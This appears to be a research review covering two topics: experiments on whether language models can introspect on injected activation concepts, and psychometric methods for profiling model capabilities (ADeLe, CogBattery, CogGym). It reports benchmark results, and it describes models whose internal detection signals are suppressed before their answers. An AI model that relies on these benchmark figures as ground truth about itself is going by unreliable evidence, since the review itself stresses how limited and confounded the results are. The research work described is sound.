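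Lindsey tested two simple explanations. An injection might make the model say yes to anything, but injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, so he tried a version that invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of injections.

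In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the word, did not have this effect. The model was evidently comparing the word with something it had computed earlier. This comes closer to the use of internal information that Singh and colleagues ask for, though a circuit that only checks whether a word fits earlier activations could produce the same result without representing an intention.

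Lindsey acknowledges that failures were much more common than successes, that he tried only a few prompts, and that injections don't occur in normal use. The model also embellished its reports. When it said that an injected thought felt like someone turning on a light in a dark room, he could verify that it had detected the right concept but not that anything felt that way. He didn't directly show that the model represents its own state. The yes-or-no question was meant to provide indirect evidence of this, since a tendency to say "dust" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He suggests that the mechanism may only detect activations that are unusual in their context, and he draws no conclusion about consciousness.

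### An unusual state without an injection

A detector for unusual activations would explain Lindsey's results because, in his experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials that separate unusual states from injections. In their "gaslight" condition, a passage at the start of the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with, say, sushi and must mention it in every reply. This should put the model in an unusual state without an injection.

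In one version, the model could answer only that the experimenters had injected a thought or that they hadn't. The table shows how often three of the models claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Thought injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often after a suggestive prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern best, also claimed an injection on many gaslight trials. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever claimed an injection under any condition, so we can learn little from its results.

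A model with only two options might reasonably choose "injection" for a prompt designed to plant a thought. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The models still failed to separate the two kinds of manipulation reliably. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B claimed an injection on 40.2% of injection trials and 17.3% of gaslight trials, so it could distinguish them to some extent. But it attributed almost as many of the injection trials, 37.6%, to prompt manipulation.

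The failure with three options is weaker evidence against introspection than it looks. The gaslight passage is visible in the prompt, so a model could recognise most of these trials just by reading. Llama-3.1-70B answered that nothing had happened on 55.0% of them, so it evidently failed at something besides introspection, perhaps at understanding what counted as a manipulation. The models also best detected injections in the first eight layers, close to the input, whereas Lindsey's worked best much later in the network. An early injection may be harder to distinguish from a change in the text.

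Lindsey found some evidence that Claude can distinguish an injected concept from the text it reads. When he injected an unrelated concept while Claude read a sentence, Claude could often name the concept when asked what it was thinking about, and repeat the sentence exactly when asked to. He thinks different attention heads may retrieve the two kinds of information, which need not involve much self-knowledge.

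Singh and colleagues note that a model could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, so they don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They also note that a model could learn to tell the two manipulations apart without representing its states at all. The gaslight trials still undermine the inference from "it detected the injection" to "it knows that its activations were altered". Until someone runs such trials on Claude, Lindsey's results don't support that inference for Claude either.

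### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect only that something is unusual and have to get the name of the concept in some other way. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of injections in coherent replies, but it identified the concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for identification. Neither model claimed an injection on any control trial.

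When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", both models tended to guess words that were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concept. If they had partial access to the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "ocean" for "river". There is a hint of a similar pattern in Lindsey's data. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed an injection when there was none, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

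Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct guesses to steering itself, which makes a model more likely to produce the injected word. To test whether detection and identification are separate, they replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the concept, such as "Bread". In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In Llama, the increases were closer together, at 9.3 and 7.8 points. When they stopped steering Qwen before it began its reply, correct identification dropped sharply. They compare their account with that of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which, on this reading, people notice something unusual in their processing and then make up an explanation of what it was.

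Their controls also show how easily steering produces false claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At a setting where this happened less, it still claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, and Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of introspection. That seems right for this setting, but they chose it partly because claims about the other model were rare there, so the difference is probably larger than at a typical setting.

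### Signals that don't reach the answer

Some models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a stricter version of the injection test. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance, then stopped steering and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. The model could not infer the answer from its own text or respond to ongoing steering, so any information about the injection had to come from the activations it had stored for the earlier tokens.

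When asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a network's earlier states can influence its later ones. The probabilities rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If these averages are treated as false-alarm and hit rates, d' rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2. The document's claim that the model could introspect might have made it more likely to say yes regardless of injection, but that would also have raised the false-alarm rate, which reached only 0.8%.

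To locate the signal, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped steeply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. Even when these models answered "no" after an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials.

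Middle layers also contained information about which concept it was. The researchers injected one of nine concepts, gave the model a numbered list in shuffled order, and read its choice at layer 62. They measured the match between injected and chosen concepts as mutual information:

I = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))]

Here x is the injected concept, y is the chosen one, and the sum covers every pair. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely concepts. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

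Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such readings may show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, even though the result seems to answer it. Detection was at chance with the prompt that worked best for identification.

Other results are hard to reconcile with a dependable ability to introspect. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, adding meaningless filler text raised accuracy from 68% to 84%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. After an injection, Qwen's responses to factual questions with obvious answers hardly changed, but its responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts,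 they shifted more than its responses to the question about injected thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own states in the strong sense.

### How detection works and how training changes it

If models detect injections but don't report them, something must be suppressing the report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point to a possible mechanism that Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found in Gemma-3-27B. By default, "gate" features in the later layers make the model answer no. An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which weaken the gates. When the researchers removed directions associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model lacked this ability before the later stages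 of training. Lindsey, a co-author of the paper, had already found that versions of some Claude models with less training to refuse did better on his test.

This is strong evidence that a low detection rate can reflect a habit of denial, but much weaker evidence for introspection in the strong sense. Macar and colleagues count a model as introspectively aware if it claims to detect an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't, which requires only a d' above zero. The circuit they describe could also be a more elaborate version of the rule about large activations. That depends on what the evidence carriers respond to, which researchers could test with gaslight prompts, for example.

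Developers can also train models to detect injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-7B detected only 1.2% of injections before further training but detected them reliably afterward, even when the vector was present at a single token. Singh and colleagues cite a larger model, trained by Rivera and Africa, that detected 95.5% with no false alarms. Such models plainly have access to information that isn't in their input. But training may have given them a mechanism for this one task, so their success is weak evidence about whether other models introspect without such training.

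### Reporting learned preferences

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues avoids injections altogether, and Singh and colleagues consider it the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each shopping for something different, such as a condo or a refrigerator. Every option had five numerical attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. An option's value was

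value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x is an attribute and w its weight. The training data contained the resulting choices but never the weights. The models' later choices showed that they had learned the weights well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The models couldn't have guessed these weights from common sense, because the weights were random. The same models without this training gave reports that were almost uncorrelated with the weights. The models also couldn't look back at their choices, because those weren't in the conversation.

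Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people not included in that training. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The models therefore probably learned more than a trick that works only for the invented shoppers.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so the self-knowledge is real but limited. It meets the condition of privileged access relative to an observer who sees only one conversation. An observer who could make the model choose thousands of times could estimate the weights, as the researchers did, so the result might not meet Song and colleagues' definition, depending on how they count the computation required. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the result also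 doesn't establish whether the model uses second-order computation. Training on a person's choices could have stored a fact such as "this buyer cares about ceiling height", which the model later recalls without monitoring how it decides. The experiment tests reports of lasting preferences, whereas Lindsey's tests reports of what is in the activations at a particular moment.

### Shiller's replications

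In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy", partly because a model that identifies as an AI without mental states may deny detecting anything, and partly because explanations that don't involve introspection account for much of the apparent success when he tests them. He thinks these complications generally weaken the case for introspection but don't settle the matter.

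Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that we shouldn't presume current training is likely to produce introspection. A reader who already thought it likely could accept all his results and remain more optimistic than he is. But his assumption is reasonable, since models never encounter injections in ordinary training, and Lindsey himself thinks that any detector must have developed for some other purpose.

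The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models, and outsiders can't inject anything into their activations. Shiller argues that open models show similar effects for less interesting reasons, so researchers with access to the internals of closed models now have to show that their models are different. Anthropic could begin by running the gaslight trials on Claude, with injections in the later layers, where Lindsey's injections worked best.

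## From test scores to an estimate of capability

ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, but this figure depends on the difficulty of the stories as well as on the model. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. A capacity should be a property of the model and should help predict its results on tests it hasn't yet been given.

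Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare estimating capability from test scores to judging a high jumper. We learn little from hearing that an athlete cleared 85% of her attempts unless we also know the height of the bar. But if we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

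### Ability, demand and misunderstood instructions

The simplest model puts a subject's ability and an item's demand on the same scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

When ability equals demand, the chance of success is 0.50. For a subject with an ability of 2, the formula gives:

| Demand | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

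This subject would score about 81% on a test with equal numbers of items at demands 0 and 1, and about 19% on a test with equal numbers at demands 3 and 4. A researcher who knew the items' demands could work out from either score that the subject's ability was 2.

Understanding the instructions is an auxiliary demand. If the subject understands them only half the time and always fails when it doesn't, its chance of success at a demand of 1 is 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.37. Its ability is still 2, but a researcher who used the simple formula would estimate it at about 0.45.

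Very easy items would expose the mistake. At a demand of −4, a subject whose ability really was 0.45 would succeed 99% of the time, while one that misunderstood half the instructions would still succeed only 50%. This is why control tasks that keep the instructions but require almost none of the capacity are useful.

### Bayesian triangulation

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to several abilities at once. It uses Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena in which a program controls an agent that looks for rewards. In one task, the reward is behind one of three walls. The agent needs object permanence to know that the reward still exists, memory to know which wall it is behind, and navigation to get there. An agent that fails could lack any of these. But if it does well on other tasks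 that require memory or difficult navigation, it probably lacks object permanence.

Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. They write down how each ability and each feature of a task should affect success, then use Bayes' theorem to find the abilities that best explain an agent's passes and failures. If a task requires two abilities and neither can make up for the other, they multiply the chances of success, as in the example with the instructions. They also allow for random errors and for biases, such as a preference for going left.

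Educational testers often use a related method, item response theory, in which they estimate an item's difficulty from how a group of people did on it. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which later applied Burden's method to groups of agents, points out that researchers using Burden's method instead specify the demands in advance. One agent's estimated abilities therefore don't change when other agents join the sample.

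The team first analysed how 68 entrants to an Animal-AI competition performed on 69 simple tasks. For entrants with middling scores, the estimated abilities predicted success on new tasks better than the average score did. But nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so the researchers couldn't check the estimates directly.

For that check, half the team invented 30 simulated agents with known abilities and generated their results on a set of object-permanence tests. The other half tried to work out each agent's profile from the results alone, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. They did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed because of some other weakness.

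The statistical model did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with rules such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It had no term for such rules. The typical error in estimated object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended entirely on features in the model.

### Ability profiles for language models

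Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 to 5 or more, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The Sally-Anne test, for example, might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

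A model's ability in each area is defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

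The ratings also helped to predict which questions a model would get right. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84 for questions like those already analysed, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score gives an area of 0.5, because every question gets the same chance of success. The ratings evidently reflect real differences in difficulty. But six of the ratings predicted success about as well as all of them, so the results don't show that models have 18 separate abilities.

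Zhou and colleagues left out working memory, which they consider "not very insightful" for AI systems. Prunty and colleagues included it, along with theory of mind and metacognition, in their list of 18 capacities. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate how much each of 19,535 questions demands these capacities. The two models' ratings agreed fairly well for theory of mind (rank correlation 0.81), but less well for metacognition (0.44) and working memory (0.39).

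Prunty and colleagues found that questions requiring one capacity often required several others, which made the capacities hard to separate. They therefore merged working memory, metacognition, cognitive flexibility and pattern recognition into one dimension, and theory of mind and emotion perception into another. As a result, their profiles of six Google and OpenAI models can't show whether any model is better at working memory than at metacognition. The merging was based only on ratings of the questions, so it isn't evidence about how the models are organised.

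They also had to decide how abilities combine. Suppose a model exceeds a question's demand by 2 on one dimension and falls short by 2 on another. If strength fully compensates for weakness, the average margin is 0 and the chance of success is 0.50. If the weaker ability decides the result, the chance is 0.12. Prunty and colleagues used a rule in between. Leaving out a constant for overall difficulty, it gives

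combined margin = −ln[(exp(−2) + exp(2)) / 2] ≈ −1.3

and a chance of about 0.21. With this rule, they recovered the relative strengths of 20 simulated agents well, with a correlation of 0.92. This was an easier test than Burden's, however, because the simulated agents followed the same rule that the analysis assumed. Whether real models combine abilities in this way is unknown.

All six models had similar profiles. They were strong on factual memory, language and social cognition, and weak on object permanence. The two Gemini 3 models stood out mainly in planning and in the dimension that includes working memory and metacognition.

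### CogBattery

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Developing the PsyCogMetrics AI Lab to Evaluate Large Language Models* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the standard checks. Scores on tests of the same capacity should correlate (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different capacities should not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity). For instance, scores on two working memory tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on false-belief stories.

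*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who couldn't find an acceptable way to fit language models' benchmark scores to human-style groups of capabilities. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 open models text versions of 13 tasks from psychological research on working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition, and compared the results with published human data for each task. The models came from 23 families and had 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Only three of them wrote out their reasoning before answering.

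| Task | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Loss of accuracy when reciting backwards | 0.047 | 0.419 |
| 2-back | False alarms on ordinary letters | 0.071 | 0.328 |
| Operation span | Accuracy in recalling letters | 0.763 | 0.582 |
| Stroop (naming a colour, ignoring a word) | Extra errors when the two conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 |
| Flanker | Extra errors when neighbours conflict | 0.059 | 0.125 |
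| Go/no-go | Responses when none is due | 0.214 | 0.254 |
| Word-list learning | Words gained per round | 1.549 | −0.287 |
| Word recognition | Extra false alarms for words related to the list | 0.457 | 0.164 |
| Source memory | Loss of accuracy with direct quotation | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| False belief | Accuracy | 0.983 | 0.772 |
| Nested mental states | Loss of accuracy per extra level | 0.017 | 0.004 |
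| General knowledge with confidence ratings | Area under the type-2 ROC curve | 0.714 | 0.573 |
| Wagering on one's own answers | Always placing the same wager | no figure | 37 of 54 |

The flanker and go/no-go differences could be due to chance. Some of the other differences reflect the conversion of the tests to text. The word list, for example, stayed in the models' context window, so they recalled 13.5 of its 16 words in the first round and had little left to learn.

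On the 2-back task, people and models both made more false alarms on lures than on ordinary letters. But the models also reported a match for a third of the ordinary letters, so a study that looked only for the lure effect would have overstated how humanlike they were. Such errors were rare in Gong's experiments, which used different models but also gave them solved examples and correct earlier answers. Hou and colleagues gave no practice and left each model's own earlier answers in view, so some of the false alarms may come from confusion about the task. Only the three models that wrote out their reasoning beat people at telling true matches from lures.

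The gap on false-belief stories came mostly from smaller models. Only two of the nine largest models that answered directly, all with at least 27 billion parameters, scored below the human average. Depending on how the researchers presented the stories, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got all 14 main questions right.

On the general-knowledge questions, the models were less accurate than people (65.9% against 72.2%) but more confident (85.9% against 79.3%). Their stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. But in the 41 models with enough questions for the comparison, answer-token probabilities gave an area of 0.763, slightly better than people's ratings. Steyvers and Peters had described the same gap between probabilities and stated confidence.

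In the wagering task, models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time but always placed the low bet. This could reflect poor metacognition or a preference for that bet's label. Hou and colleagues reran the task with 51 models, calling the bets A and B and swapping which letter meant the larger one. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whatever it meant, and only seven consistently followed the amount, so the task had mostly measured a preference for a label.

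### Human groups against random groups

Hou and colleagues then asked whether the five human categories helped to predict models' scores. They left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general level on the other 12 tasks. They then added its results on other tasks in the same category to the prediction. If the three working memory tasks draw on a shared capacity, adding a model's scores on two of them should improve the prediction of its score on the third.

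Adding the categories reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so the true effect could be zero. The 13 tasks can be divided into groups of the same sizes as the human categories in 600,600 ways, and 14.6% of those groupings did at least as well, which is too many to rule out luck.

The test could probably have detected task groupings as strong as those found in people. The researchers simulated scores with about the strength of grouping found in one human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one. But the human evidence is limited too, because no group of people had taken all 13 tasks. In a sample of 345 people who had taken five of them, the categories were more distinct than in the models, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

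The clearest pattern in the models' scores was a general dimension that accounted for 39% of the variation. Scores on this dimension rose with model size, but larger models were not consistently closer to people. The results may not hold for the strongest systems, because the panel included no closed models and nearly all of its models answered without reasoning.

### CogGym

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on a much larger scale. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format that can produce both a web page for human participants and a matching prompt for a model. An AI agent drafted each conversion, and a researcher checked it against the original. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, and many involve questions with no right answer. A participant might have to judge, for instance, how much blame each person deserves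 for a bad outcome.

The researchers ran 50 models ten times on each item and compared the models' average answers with people's. They measured fit with R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages, where 1 is a perfect fit. To estimate the best fit they could expect, they also compared random halves of the human participants with each other.

| Type of experiment | Best model | People compared with people |
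|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Faulty conversions or unreliable data don't explain most of this gap. When 521 new participants took 15 of the converted experiments, their answers fitted the original human data with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is also unlikely to result from Gemini reasoning better than people. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people scored 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini matched people better where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments from the materials alone, but whether it recognised a paper had no clear relationship with how well it fitted the data.

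In CogGym, larger open models matched human answers more closely. CogBattery's results differed, perhaps because CogGym measures agreement in average judgements, while CogBattery tests for particular errors. Neither result directly establishes whether a model has a capacity, since a model could match people's judgements by a different method, or have the capacity and still disagree with people about blame.

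The fit also varied widely within topics such as theory of mind and causal reasoning, sometimes between experiments in the same paper. Knowing only that an experiment was about theory of mind was therefore not enough to predict well how closely a model would match people on it.

### Absent, differently organised or badly measured

The weak grouping of scores in CogBattery is poor evidence that the capacities are absent. The analysis relies on differences between models, so it would miss a capacity that all models had to the same degree. If all 54 had equally good working memory, their scores on the three memory tasks would vary only for other reasons and might not correlate at all. Hou and colleagues agree that their test can't show that models lack these capacities.

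A different organisation is more plausible. If many models use one signal for anything outdated, as in Sahin and colleagues' experiments, false-belief scores might correlate more with scores on other tests of tracking changes than with scores on other social tasks. Reciting digits from visible text and selecting the right letter in n-back may also have little in common for a model, which would fit de Langis and colleagues' finding of strong storage and weak control. In CogBattery, the correlation between digit span and n-back scores was 0.08 for models and 0.32 for people. If the human categories don't match how models' abilities are divided, that would support Shevlin and Halina's call for new terms. But Hou and colleagues tried two other groupings, one by type of response and one derived from the models' own scores, and neither clearly improved the predictions.

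Bad measurement is a less speculative explanation for part of the result. The metacognition category contained only two tasks, and one of them mostly recorded which label a model preferred. The other tasks gave consistent scores, with reliabilities of at least 0.87, but a model that misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time will also get consistent scores.

Changing a model's activations could help distinguish the last two explanations. In Gong's experiments, removing competing items from the activations helped with n-back. Researchers could test whether the same change helps a model report the latest of several blood-pressure readings, which requires updating, or repeat digits, as in digit span. If it helped with the readings but not the digits, n-back and updating would probably share a mechanism that digit span doesn't need, even though psychologists use all three to study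 working memory.
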